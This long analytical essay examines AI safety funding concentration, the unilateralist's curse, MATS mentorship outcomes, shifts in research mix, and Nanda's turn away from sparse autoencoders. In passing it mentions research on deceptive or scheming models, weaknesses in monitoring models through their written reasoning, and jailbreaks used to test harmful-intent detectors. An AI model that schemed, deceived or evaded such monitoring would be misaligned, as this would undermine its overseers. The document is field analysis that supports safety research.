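Lewars declares a conflict of interest. He runs Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and manages a global health fund that could grow if donors spread their money more widely. He tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. His argument covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, and he does not want Coefficient Giving to shrink.

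He compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He thinks that if the largest funder left, many grantees would have no other funder able to take over as their main supporter. One program officer's uncertain judgement can then decide whether an organisation survives. This is a real possibility at Coefficient Giving, where few people need to approve a typical grant.

Applicants learn to anticipate what such a funder likes. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" The funder never sees the ideas that applicants drop, as with the topics that Open Philanthropy marked down in its 2025 call. This could narrow research even if every grantmaker were open-minded.

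Lewars also worries about blind spots. Even excellent grantmakers have biases and limited time, so when one misses something, somebody elsewhere should be able to fund it. He doubts that a large organisation can get the same benefit by encouraging its own staff to disagree, because he expects people in separate organisations to think more independently than the same people would in one office.

A scandal at a dominant funder could also bring down everyone else in the field. Such a funder has to assess $100 million grants alongside $100,000 ones, which call for different timetables and levels of caution. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025, and Lewars doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year. If AI fortunes bring in much more than that, the excess could go unspent.

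His argument fits AI safety a little less well than it used to. He describes Coefficient Giving as at least ten times larger than almost every other funder in the field, but on the 2026 forecasts, Longview Philanthropy would give about a third as much. A funder of that size could keep many grantees going if it were willing to back work that Coefficient Giving had turned down.

Lewars himself raises several objections. New funders might hire experienced grantmakers away from existing ones, make worse decisions at first, and lose economies of scale. Two funders can also accidentally pay for the same work. And if new funders hire people with the same background and views, they will add little diversity. He replies that there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This reply is more convincing for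 global health than for alignment, where a grantmaker has to judge technical research.

### When the most optimistic funder decides

Of the objections, the unilateralist's curse seems to trouble Lewars most. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in a 2016 paper. They consider a group of people who share the same goals, each of whom could take some step alone. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

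This can happen even if nobody in the group is reckless. Each person estimates the step's net benefit, and some estimates will be too high by chance. If anyone can act alone, the person with the highest estimate decides, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefit. In a larger group, the highest estimate is likely to be higher.

Suppose each funder independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a project, either by backing a harmful one or by rejecting a good one. The chance that at least one of *n* funders backs a harmful project is then 1 − 0.8^*n*, and the chance that all of them reject a good one is 0.2^*n*.

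| Funders | Someone backs a harmful project | Nobody backs a good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | less than 0.1% |
| 15 | 96% | less than 0.1% |
| 5, if three must agree | 6% | 6% |

The first four rows show that adding funders reduces blind spots but worsens the curse. A second funder lowers the chance that a good project goes unfunded by 16 points and raises the chance that a harmful one gets funded by the same amount. If good and harmful projects are equally common and matter equally, the two effects cancel out. A third funder would raise the chance of backing a harmful project by another 13 points, but would lower the chance of missing a good one by only 3.

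Lewars answers that he wants a handful of large, professional funders, and expects fewer than fifteen. But if fifteen funders each decided alone, at least one would almost certainly back the harmful project, so keeping the number small is not enough. His better answer is that the funders should discuss their assessments with each other. He cites Bostrom and colleagues, who recommend sharing information carefully and following a principle of conformity, under which people hold back from acting alone when others in their position disagree. The last row of the table shows why this could help. If five funders back a project only when at least three approve, both kinds of mistake are much rarer than with a single funder.

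Lewars also doubts that one dominant funder is safe from the curse's consequences. He writes that a lone funder is "the one actor who can never be talked down." The OpenAI grant that Ngo criticized may be an example. A second large funder could have objected before Open Philanthropy made the grant, though it could not have vetoed it.

The table assumes that funders make their mistakes independently. If new funders hire from the same small community and consult the same advisors, they will tend to approve and reject the same projects. If they always agreed, having five funders would solve neither problem, because they would make the same decisions as one. So the benefit of a second Coefficient Giving depends partly on how uniform the field already is.

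Conformity among funders also makes unusual research harder to fund. If most grantmakers dislike agent foundations, a rule that three of five must approve would leave it without money, even if one funder had good reasons to support it. Funders could keep the rule for projects that might do serious harm, such as helping an AI company build more powerful systems, and decide independently on the rest. A mistaken grant for a few years of mathematics would mostly waste money and time, and such an agenda may never attract more than one enthusiastic funder.

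## Do trainees stay with their mentor's agenda?

Supporters of concentrated backing expect new fellows to strengthen a champion's team, while critics expect them to carry the champion's assumptions into the rest of the field. Both groups assume that a few months with a mentor will affect what people work on for years.

The number of people a mentorship program adds to an agenda depends heavily on how many trainees stay with it. Suppose a stream trains six fellows a year. If 80% of theفellows working on its agenda stay from one year to the next, the number of current and former fellows working on it will level off at 30. If only 20% stay, it will level off at seven or eight, most of them current fellows.

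### What alumni told MATS

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work: 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers.

Alumni with good jobs in the field may be more likely to answer such a survey than those who gave up. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. If none of those 85 worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share could be well below 78%.

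MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. When alumni explained how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The anonymous analysis that reports these answers warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni. Its summary also does not match its table. The summary puts the share working at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+", but the table shows at least 83% in every cohort.

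MATS now says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. That may well be right, but it doesn't measure how many stayed with their mentor's agenda. A fellow who trains in interpretability and then moves to AI governance counts as a success in all of these figures, although the mentor's agenda has lost a researcher. Neither survey appears to have measured such moves directly.

The written answers in the 2024 survey come closer to addressing this question. One person had started graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research begun at MATS. Another, at Imperial College, was trying to turn an idea from the program into a PhD project. A third had a postdoctoral post on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. One alum had kept up a research conversation with their mentor for almost two years, and another thought the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly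 internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Some alumni clearly absorbed a great deal from their mentors, but we can't tell from a handful of quotations how common that was.

### What former fellows did next

Any count of trainees who stay with their mentor's agenda should start after the extension. In spring 2024, almost everyone who took an extension wanted to finish research begun in the main program, so a count at that point would have included nearly all of them. But their mentors were already less involved, and one fellow, Sara Price, valued the chance to work more with people from other streams. Most of the 16 who answered a survey near the end were unsure about their career direction, and some wondered which agendas were most promising.

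*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 18 of the 36 fellows answered a follow-up about five months after the extension. Of those who answered, a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing PhDs, and three people had no job. Alumni without a job or a grant may have to leave an agenda they still believe in, so leaving does not always show independent thinking.

MATS also publishes career histories of selected alumni, including four who trained under Evan Hubinger. Johannes Treutlein seems to have stayed closest to him. Treutlein wrote a paper with Hubinger on the risks of models trained to make predictions, began a PhD at CHAI, and since 2024 has worked on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic, Hubinger's employer. Nina Panickssery also went to Anthropic, but her main paper from the program applied steering vectors to Llama 2, and the idea of steering came more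 from Turner's stream than from Hubinger's.

The other two founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn published work on interpretability and now runs Apollo Research. Jesse Hoogland joined Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI but became interested in how systems develop during training. He helped organise two conferences that led to a new agenda, developmental interpretability, and now runs Timaeus. A fifth alum, Thomas Larsen, trained under John Wentworth and then Nate Soares, continued his work at MIRI, and left to found an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy.

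These careers show that fellows can leave their mentor's agenda and do well, but they probably make leaving look more common than it is. Three of the five founded organisations, while around 10% of all alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup. Founders are especially likely to have their own ideas. A program advertising itself also has good reason to feature them, because their careers make more striking profiles than those of alumni who kept working on their mentor's experiments.

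Treutlein's case also shows that staying with a mentor's agenda is hard to define. His topic changed, but he may still see the problem much as Hubinger does. A fellow can keep a mentor's method but drop the theory behind it, or find a better method for the same theory.

Alumni who become mentors have the most influence on whether an agenda continues, and they too have differed in how closely they stayed with their mentor's work. Alex Cloud became a mentor in the stream where he had trained. Hobbhahn and Panickssery also became mentors, but each had already worked on something other than Hubinger's main subject. A count of alumni mentors would therefore show little about whether agendas are passed on unless it also recorded what each one teaches.

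In August 2026, MATS announced a Residency that offers experienced researchers 6 to 24 months of support. One of its three tracks is for people founding a new agenda or organisation, and people who want to extend an existing agenda are not eligible for it. This track gives alumni a way to leave a mentor's agenda without finding an employer who likes their idea. Few alumni will be able to use it, since the Residency takes at most 30 people a year across all three tracks, far fewer than a single MATS cohort.

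### Mentors and students in other sciences

Researchers who study scientific careers have much better data, because large databases link scientists to their supervisors and their papers. Their main difficulty is that good students seek out good mentors, so a mentor may contribute little to a student's later success.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get around this with data on 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They put mentors into groups of six, matched on 11 characteristics such as citations and number of students. One mentor in each group went on to win a scientific prize. The future winners' students were 2.1 times as likely as the other students to win a prize themselves, even though both took first jobs at universities of similar rank, which suggests that they were about equally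 promising.

Protégés were also more successful when they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. In the statistical model, the odds of winning a prize are about 78% lower (1.5 lower in log odds) for protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentor than for those who wrote none with them.

This result is about which students succeed and doesn't show how many leave their mentor's topics. The matching made the mentors comparable, but it didn't make the students who left comparable to those who stayed. The most able students may find it easier to leave.

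Mentors may also fail to see the value of a trainee leaving their agenda. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study of 62 highly productive mentors, who were asked about their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly named people whose careers closely resembled their own. If MATS mentors have the same tendency, they will be more willing to endorse an extension for a fellow who follows their agenda.

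For most scientists, independence seems to come slowly. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, analysed over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They treated two papers as related if later papers cited them together, and used this to sort each mentee's work into the mentor's main topics, the mentor's minor topics and new topics. On average, mentees' total impact from new topics overtook their impact from the mentor's main topics only after about 20 years. Citations build up slowly, so mentees' work probably shifted to new topics sooner than that. The sample excludes scientists with fewer than 20 papers, and therefore many who left research early.

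Xing and colleagues also qualify the advice to break away from a mentor's work. Mentees had the most impact when their work was moderately distant from their mentor's, and less when it was very close or very far. Those who eventually outdid their mentors tended to start with topics that were minor in their mentors' work. By analogy, a fellow might do best to work on a problem that a champion has noticed but mostly ignored.

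In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had trained under one mentor for a PhD and another as a postdoc. To measure similarity, they compared the wording of each person's paper abstracts, leaving out joint papers. They counted the 40% of trainees who later trained someone else as having continued in academic research.

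Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors did dissimilar work and their own work resembled both. Ma and colleagues, whose finding seems to conflict with this, measured a different kind of success. Staying close to a mentor's work may help a trainee get a permanent job, while moving away from it may help them win a prize decades later.

Combining two mentors' ideas can also fail. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. Scientists whose supervisors had different expertise were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none.

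People can stay in a mentor's circle without working with the mentor. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that in several fields, students of late-career advisors were more likely than students of early-career advisors to publish with their advisor's collaborators, without the advisor, within five years of their PhD. A former alignment fellow might never publish with their mentor again but still work with the mentor's closest colleagues, so counting only papers written with the mentor would miss much of the mentor's influence.

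### How a fellowship differs from a PhD

A PhD student usually works under one supervisor for years, and by 2015 the life scientists in Liénard and colleagues' data were spending another 4.1 years on average as postdocs. A MATS fellowship lasts about twelve weeks, or up to roughly 15 months with an extension. Fellows therefore have much less time to absorb a mentor's way of thinking, and less work to abandon if they change direction. Some fellows then start a PhD, where a new supervisor has years to influence them.

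But the timing of a mentorship may matter as much as its length. Liénard and colleagues found that the postdoctoral mentor, who comes just before the first permanent job, influenced a trainee's career more than the PhD mentor did. A MATS mentor may also be the last one a fellow has before joining the field. In the 2024 alumni survey, 80% of respondents had no PhD, so many had probably not yet settled on a specialty that could compete with the mentor's.

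A university department often wants a new professor to have a research program distinct from their supervisor's, while an AI safety organisation usually hires people to work on what it already does. Someone who learned AI control at MATS can apply for jobs in AI control straight away. Alignment trainees might therefore stay with their mentor's agenda longer than the academic studies suggest, even though their training is much shorter.

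### A comparison that could settle the question

A good test of whether mentors influence fellows' later agendas would compare fellows who wanted the same stream but ended up in different ones. Comparing fellows' later papers with their mentor's would not be enough. Most fellows join a stream near the top of their list, so many would have worked on that agenda anyway.

Suppose Priya and Tom have similar backgrounds, and both rank a control stream first and an interpretability stream second. Priya is placed in the control stream and Tom in the other. MATS could follow many such pairs for three years after their extensions end. If 60% of the control trainees and 55% of the interpretability trainees are then working on control, their original interests mattered far more than their mentors did. If the figures are 60% and 15%, and most of the interpretability trainees are working on interpretability,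 placement mattered a great deal.

The control mentors may have chosen Priya over Tom because she was already more committed to control. Researchers could reduce this problem by using the streams' rankings to compare applicants just above and below the last available place. An even better method would be for MATS to draw lots when two fellows are equally acceptable to two streams and would be happy in either. Ma and colleagues considered random assignment of students to mentors impossible because it might harm careers, but breaking a tie between two good options would carry little risk.

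The researchers would also need a sensible way to measure whether trainees stay with their mentor's agenda. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) used two measures in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, a study of 239,931 pairs of bioscience mentors and mentees. They measured what share of a trainee's topics from training reappeared in later papers, and what share of the people who had written papers with the trainee and mentor together wrote with the trainee again. The co-author measure would suit alignment well, but the topic measure could mislead. A fellow who worked on four topics at MATS and later published one paper on each would score 100%, even if they had also written 40 papers on something else.

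A better measure would be the share of a former fellow's later work that belongs to the mentor's agenda. People who don't know where each fellow trained could judge this from the papers. They should also look at job descriptions, since about a third of respondents to the 2024 survey had not published any alignment research. The study should use public records to follow all former fellows, including those who have left the field, so that it doesn't depend on volunteers.

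One cohort would be too small for the study. Even if all 90 fellows from summer 2026 who ranked their preferences were suitable, the margin of error on the difference between those who got their first choice and those who didn't would be about 21 percentage points either way. Four similar cohorts would halve that margin.

MATS could get a rougher answer sooner from its older cohorts, whose members have had time to change agendas. It has application records from four cohorts before summer 2026 and data on alumni publications. In most of those rounds, streams reviewed their own applicants, so researchers could look for people whom one stream rejected and another accepted, and see which of the two agendas they work on now.

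## Has the range of research narrowed?

Finding out whether alignment research has narrowed requires looking at the mix of work, because the share of trainees who keep their mentor's agenda doesn't settle the question. The field could narrow even if most trainees left their mentor's agenda, since they might all move to the same one, and it could stay broad if every trainee kept their mentor's agenda, provided the mentors differed enough.

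A research field can narrow in several ways. It might have fewer agendas than it used to. It might have just as many, but with most of its researchers working on one or two. Or its researchers might be spread evenly across a dozen nominally different agendas while nearly all of them share the same assumptions.

### A measure of unevenness

Crowding is the easiest of these to measure. One way is to square each agenda's share of the researchers and add the squares. Four agendas with 25% each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one agenda has 70% and three others have 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equally large agendas that would be just as concentrated, which is 4 in the even case and about 1.9 in the lopsided one. Economists use the same sum to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

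The result depends on how the categories are drawn. Splitting one category in two lowers the sum even if nobody has changed what they work on, and MATS has redrawn its categories several times.

### Interpretability's share of MATS

In summer 2023, about a third of MATS projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. One reader of these figures thought both shares should be at most half as large, because the program seemed to favour work with quick, visible results. Wentworth later made a similar complaint about the whole field.

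Interpretability then grew. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 52% of the talks at that cohort's symposium were on interpretability and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability took up the whole first day of the two-day event. MATS had about 60 fellows when the field had about 500 technical researchers, so staff worried that they might unintentionally skew the whole field. They planned to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and add evaluations, control, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

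In winter 2024-25, interpretability researchers made up 28% of MATS mentor applicants but only 18% of those accepted. MATS says it "deliberately rebalanced its research portfolio". Comparing this 18% with the 52% would exaggerate the change, because the 52% is a share of talks, not mentors. Among fellows, interpretability's share still fell by almost half in one year, from 44% to 23%.

Interpretability had a larger share of fellows than of mentors because its streams were large. Its seven mentors had 18 fellows, or 2.6 each, while the six governance mentors had eight, or 1.3 each. The large streams made up for some of what the area had lost when MATS chose mentors.

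The best figures for the next two cohorts come from the posters fellows presented at the end. MATS (2025) lists 71 posters by area, and MATS (2026) lists 54.

| Area | Winter 2023-24, fellows | Winter 2024-25, fellows | Summer 2025, posters | Winter 2026, posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 23% | 15% | 31% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 31% | 30% | 24% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 22% | 20% | 11% |
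| Agency | 8% | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| Governance | – | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Security | – | – | 11% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | – | – | – |
| Sum of squared shares | about 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

"Agency" covers only agent foundations in winter 2023-24. In later cohorts it also includes cooperation between AI systems and work on how they could learn human values.

MATS's research became more evenly spread across areas when the program cut interpretability, and has stayed about as even since. The sums suggest that it broadened until summer 2025 and then narrowed a little, but much of that change comes from how the research is categorised. Security had no category of its own before summer 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2025* still mentions only five tracks. Security also overlaps with governance. One fellow of the mentor Mauricio Baker worked on verifying what a data centre computes, which MATS put under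 governance. Another asked how an AI company could prove what it uses its computers for, which MATS put under security. With the two areas combined, the sums for the last three cohorts are 0.23, 0.22 and 0.23.

Interpretability doubled its share of posters between summer 2025 and winter 2026, but the term now covers more than it did, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean an old fashion is returning. Nanda takes what MATS calls a "pragmatic approach", which can mean reading a model's written reasoning and changing parts of it to see what happens. His fellows account for eight of the 16 names on the 11 interpretability posters from summer 2025, and only one of those posters has sparse autoencoders in its title. In winter 2026, several interpretability teams, along with teams in oversight and control, asked whether people can trust a model's written reasoning. The people who run MATS don't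 seem to categorize its work consistently either. In January 2026, Kidd put about a quarter of the program in evaluations, more than twice the category's share of that winter's posters.

An area can also depend heavily on one mentor. Interpretability accounts for 18% of the names on the summer 2025 posters, but would have accounted for only 10% without Nanda's fellows.

The summer 2026 figures are not comparable with earlier ones because applicants now choose broad tracks such as Empirical and Theory, and the Empirical track includes interpretability, control and evaluations. In the anonymous analysis of MATS application records, 13 of the 34 empirical streams are in control and oversight, 11 in capability evaluations, eight in interpretability, two in security and one in none of these, with Turner's stream counted under both interpretability and control. The list omits Nanda's stream, so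 interpretability was probably slightly larger than these counts indicate. The analysis also counts streams, not the fellows in each one.

Labeling every cohort's projects with a single set of themes would remove most of these problems. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* labels projects from MATS and three other programs by theme. Doing the same for past cohorts could show a trend that doesn't depend on MATS's changing labels.

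### Did MATS resist a fashion or swap it for another?

The correction shows that a program can change its mix of research quickly if more mentors apply than it needs. In summer 2023, MATS had 15 mentors and turned away only about two others who had offered, so its portfolio mostly reflected what the available mentors wanted to teach. For winter 2024-25, it accepted fewer than half of the mentors who applied. If it had accepted the same proportion from every area, interpretability would have had about 11 mentors instead of seven, so the whole correction amounted to accepting about four fewer interpretability mentors.

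A program can still only accept people who apply. MATS approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the two cohorts after winter 2023-24, staff approached 25 and heard from seven more. In the comments on the retrospective, a reader who works in AI policy argued that MATS was partly responsible for the shortage, since another program, ERA, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance. Staff replied that ERA and similar programs were already using much of the available talent. Governance and security together accounted for 22% of the posters by winter 2026, so MATS evidently found more mentors.

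The new mix may have been just as fashionable as the old one. The places that interpretability lost went mainly to control and oversight. By then Kidd was calling control "a vital and growing component" of his own strategy and citing its support among leading figures in technical safety. A small group of well-informed people had moved MATS away from one popular agenda and towards another that was becoming popular. They may well have been right, but the shares would be the same whether they were using good judgement or following a trend.

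Staff started this change, not the advisors. They announced that they would reduce mechanistic interpretability in the same document as their plan to set up an advisory board. The advisors' ratings then helped to decide which interpretability mentors stayed. There is also little sign that new advisors brought in their own subjects. MATS added five for summer 2025, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on cooperation between AI systems. Agency, which includes that subject, accounted for 13% of the fellows before they joined and 13% of the posters afterwards.

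Funders probably also had some influence. Rocket and colleagues note that the number of fellows MATS can afford depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors. Staff therefore had a financial reason to choose mentors funders already liked, whatever the staff themselves thought about balance.

The correction also broadened the research less than the fall in interpretability's share suggests. Interpretability, control and oversight, and evaluations together accounted for 79% of the fellows in winter 2023-24 and 77% a year later. MATS had mostly moved people from one kind of experiment on current models to another. The three areas' combined share did not fall to about two-thirds until the next two cohorts, when governance and security grew.

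### Different labels, similar methods

MATS defines its Empirical track "by its methods rather than any single research agenda", and the method is hands-on work with real models. Of the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026, 107 had ticked that track, according to MATS records. Applicants could tick any number of tracks, and 36 of the 126 had ticked Theory. Still, most newcomers evidently expected to learn by experimenting on existing systems.

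The posters support the same conclusion. In summer 2025, nearly all of the 46 posters in interpretability, control and oversight, and evaluations dealt with today's language models. At least six of them, spread over all three areas, were about models' written reasoning. If future systems stop writing out their reasoning, much of that work will lose its value at the same time, even though the three areas look like independent lines of research.

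People who share a method can still catch one another's mistakes, and alignment researchers do not all defer to their peers. In winter 2026, several MATS teams found weaknesses in monitoring models by reading their reasoning, a practice on which many other projects rely. Another team argued that some apparent scheming in well-known experiments might be sycophancy, with the model trying to please the researchers.

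But researchers cannot learn much from experiments on language models about systems that work differently. One of the six agency posters that winter was about such a system. Its argument was that a brain-like AI could still be misaligned even if its designers gave it the right basic drives. MATS therefore looks fairly varied in subject but much more uniform in method. Whether that uniformity is dangerous depends on how closely future systems resemble current ones, which no one can determine by counting projects.

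### The field as a whole

The dataset of 323 events covers the whole field. Foundational and strategic work, which includes agent foundations, fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% in the period from 2024 to mid-2026. Technical safety work rose to about 60% over the same time.

These percentages represent very few events. The dataset has only nine events for the early period, so 67% is six events. It has 82 events other than grants for the recent period, and 6% of those is about five. The compiler recorded nearly as many foundational events in two and a half recent years as in the first nine years, and the share of foundational work fell because everything else grew.

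The field may not have become any more lopsided either. The dataset sorts events into four families: foundations and strategy, technical safety, governance and infrastructure, and work on AI capabilities. The sum of their squared shares is between 0.48 and 0.56 for the early period, depending on where the other three events belong, and about 0.47 for the recent period. On these figures, technical safety has simply replaced foundational work as the largest family.

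Event counts are weak evidence because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly, chose which events to record, and counted a law, a new institute and a single paper once each. The counts can be misleading, as they are for reward modelling, which trains AI systems on human judgements of their output. Its last event in the dataset is from 2017, but the number of papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Reward modelling dropped out of the safety events because AI companies had adopted it as a standard way to train their models.

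Paper counts are a somewhat better guide. The compiler searched for papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing (testing what information a model's internal activity contains), and found 69 from 2021 and 657 from 2025. That count rose more than ninefold, while the number of safety papers in a broader search rose almost elevenfold, from 351 to 3,813. The interpretability count was equal to 20% of the broader count in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, though these are not true shares because the two searches used different terms. Even so, the figures give no sign that interpretability has crowded out everything else.

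The number of organisations has also grown. The dataset lists 24 that started in 2024, a record, and seven in 2025. Many of them are very small, and counting them is a poor way to measure the number of agendas, because several organisations can share one. At least six of the new groups work on interpretability. Others added newer subjects. For example, Softmax works on alignment among many AI systems, and Formation Research studies the risk of society becoming locked into a bad state. The compiler took many of the founding dates from an earlier analysis of the field's growth, so the drop in 2025 may only reflect when that analysis ended.

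### Do papers follow the money?

The dataset also lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as that amount would produce at the field's average number of papers per dollar. If these figures were right, they would be strong evidence that grants contributed little to interpretability's growth.

But the $1 million total is almost certainly far too low. Interpretability accounted for 15% of MATS posters in summer 2025, and the same share of Open Philanthropy's $23.6 million grant to MATS that year would be over $3.5 million. Another $83.6 million in the dataset went to grants with no specific research direction, some of which may also have paid for interpretability. The total also leaves out the salaries AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers.

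The total also excludes private investment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million, which the compiler recorded separately because investors expect a return. If that money were included and the field's average stayed the same, interpretability would go from 37 times as many papers as expected to about a quarter fewer than expected.

The figures for evaluations are no more reliable. The dataset has no grants for them before 2024 and about $97 million after that, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. About $66 million of this is for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which do more than run evaluations. In summer 2023, a third of the projects at MATS, which Open Philanthropy helped fund at the time, already involved evaluations or demonstrations. The dataset had no way to assign that funding to a research direction.

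### Better models and company jobs

Some of the shift towards experiments would probably have happened without champions or funders. Early researchers had no systems capable enough to deceive anyone, so they had little choice but to work on theory. Nobody could test whether a model's written reasoning was honest until models wrote out their reasoning. In the dataset, interpretability and AI control first appear as separate directions in 2020 and 2021. They are followed in 2024 by a cluster of work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it.

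Better AI models explain the broad move from theory to experiment well, since it happened in companies, universities and government institutes that had different backers. They don't explain the shift away from interpretability between MATS's winter cohorts well, because interpretability did not become half as feasible between early 2024 and early 2025.

Jobs at AI companies could explain more of the differences between agendas. When MATS asked its winter 2023-24 fellows which organisations they wanted to see at a career fair, the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff pointed out that 61% of the fellows were working on interpretability or on oversight and control, where AI companies had some of the leading teams. The reader who works in AI policy replied that people could also have chosen those areas because they wanted the jobs. Another commenter thought that funders, too,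 had favoured the kind of research that AI companies can do.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged the bias, thought the fellows' preferences were reasonable. He argued that some alignment research needs direct access to the most advanced models and that company teams are good places for new researchers to learn. If he is right, people may choose these companies for the research, even if the salaries also appeal to them.

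MATS asked mentors to rate, out of 10, how strongly reducing the risks of AI motivated each fellow. Among fellows rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at an AI company, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher. Career-minded fellows may have preferred company mentors, or company mentors may have rated fellows more strictly. But 85% of all fellows were rated at least 6, so career ambition alone is unlikely to explain most fellows' choice of agenda.

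In MATS's large joint stream, company hiring and mentorship have become hard to separate. Fellows often go on to work for the organisations whose researchers pitched the projects. The stream can therefore give an agenda a champion, trainees and a future employer for those trainees.

Applications give some idea of what newcomers want, regardless of how many places are available. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams, and 627 applied to at least one of the 13 control and oversight streams. Streams ranked 6.8% of the interpretability applicants and 9.4% of the control and oversight applicants. By number of applicants, interpretability was still about as popular as control and oversight two years after MATS decided to cut back on interpretability. Company jobs and well-known champions such as Nanda may be among the reasons.

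Not all newcomers are seeking company jobs, though. Of the 2,203 people who applied that summer, 687 ticked Theory, where such jobs are presumably scarcer. Many of them must have ticked Empirical as well, which had no downside, so the figure shows interest in theory more than commitment to it.

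## Do champions and trainees change course when results disappoint?

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has left one of the clearest records of how a champion responded to disappointing results. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025 it reported that a much simpler tool had outperformed them, moved to other work and urged colleagues elsewhere to do the same.

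### Nanda's stream

By summer 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Seven former trainees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK AI Security Institute. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 fellows, according to his MATS mentor page, *Neel Nanda*.

For the round that began in autumn 2025, applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned. About 32 of them then entered online training that would end with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would go on to spend twelve weeks in residence, where each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week.

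Nanda's opinions therefore reach far more than eight people. He gives applicants a long list of problems that interest him. They can choose something else, but he told them he would be more excited by work close to his interests. When those interests change, applicants have a reason to choose different problems too. In summer 2025 he was already telling applicants that he doubted anyone would fully reverse-engineer a network, and that people easily waste effort on sparse autoencoders when a simpler method would do.

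### What sparse autoencoders promised

At any moment, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, few of which stand for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder turns that list, *x*, into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. Researchers train it to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list, ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of entries in *z* that are not zero, and *λ* sets the penalty for using many entries. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one concept. They could then read off what a model was thinking about, including things they had not thought to look for.

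In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nanda traced the popularity of sparse autoencoders to two papers, one by a MATS team under Lee Sharkey and one from Anthropic. He said they were "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024. Anthropic amplified one feature in its model Claude, which made the chatbot mention the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer. Nanda's team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, which took about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

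But the formula rewards using few entries, whether or not they mean anything to a person. In Nanda's example, one entry stands for "starts with E" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant", but the autoencoder can use one fewer entry if the "elephant" entry also carries the information about the first letter. The first entry then stands for something like "starts with E but is not elephant", which is little help to anyone studying first letters.

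For months, the team tried to make the rebuilt activity more accurate without using more entries. They could measure their progress, but nobody knew what score would be good enough to catch a deceptive model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

### A test the tool could fail

The team then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, reported the work in March 2025. Some requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's refusals. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, drawn from different datasets and using jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar requests, because a detector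 built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

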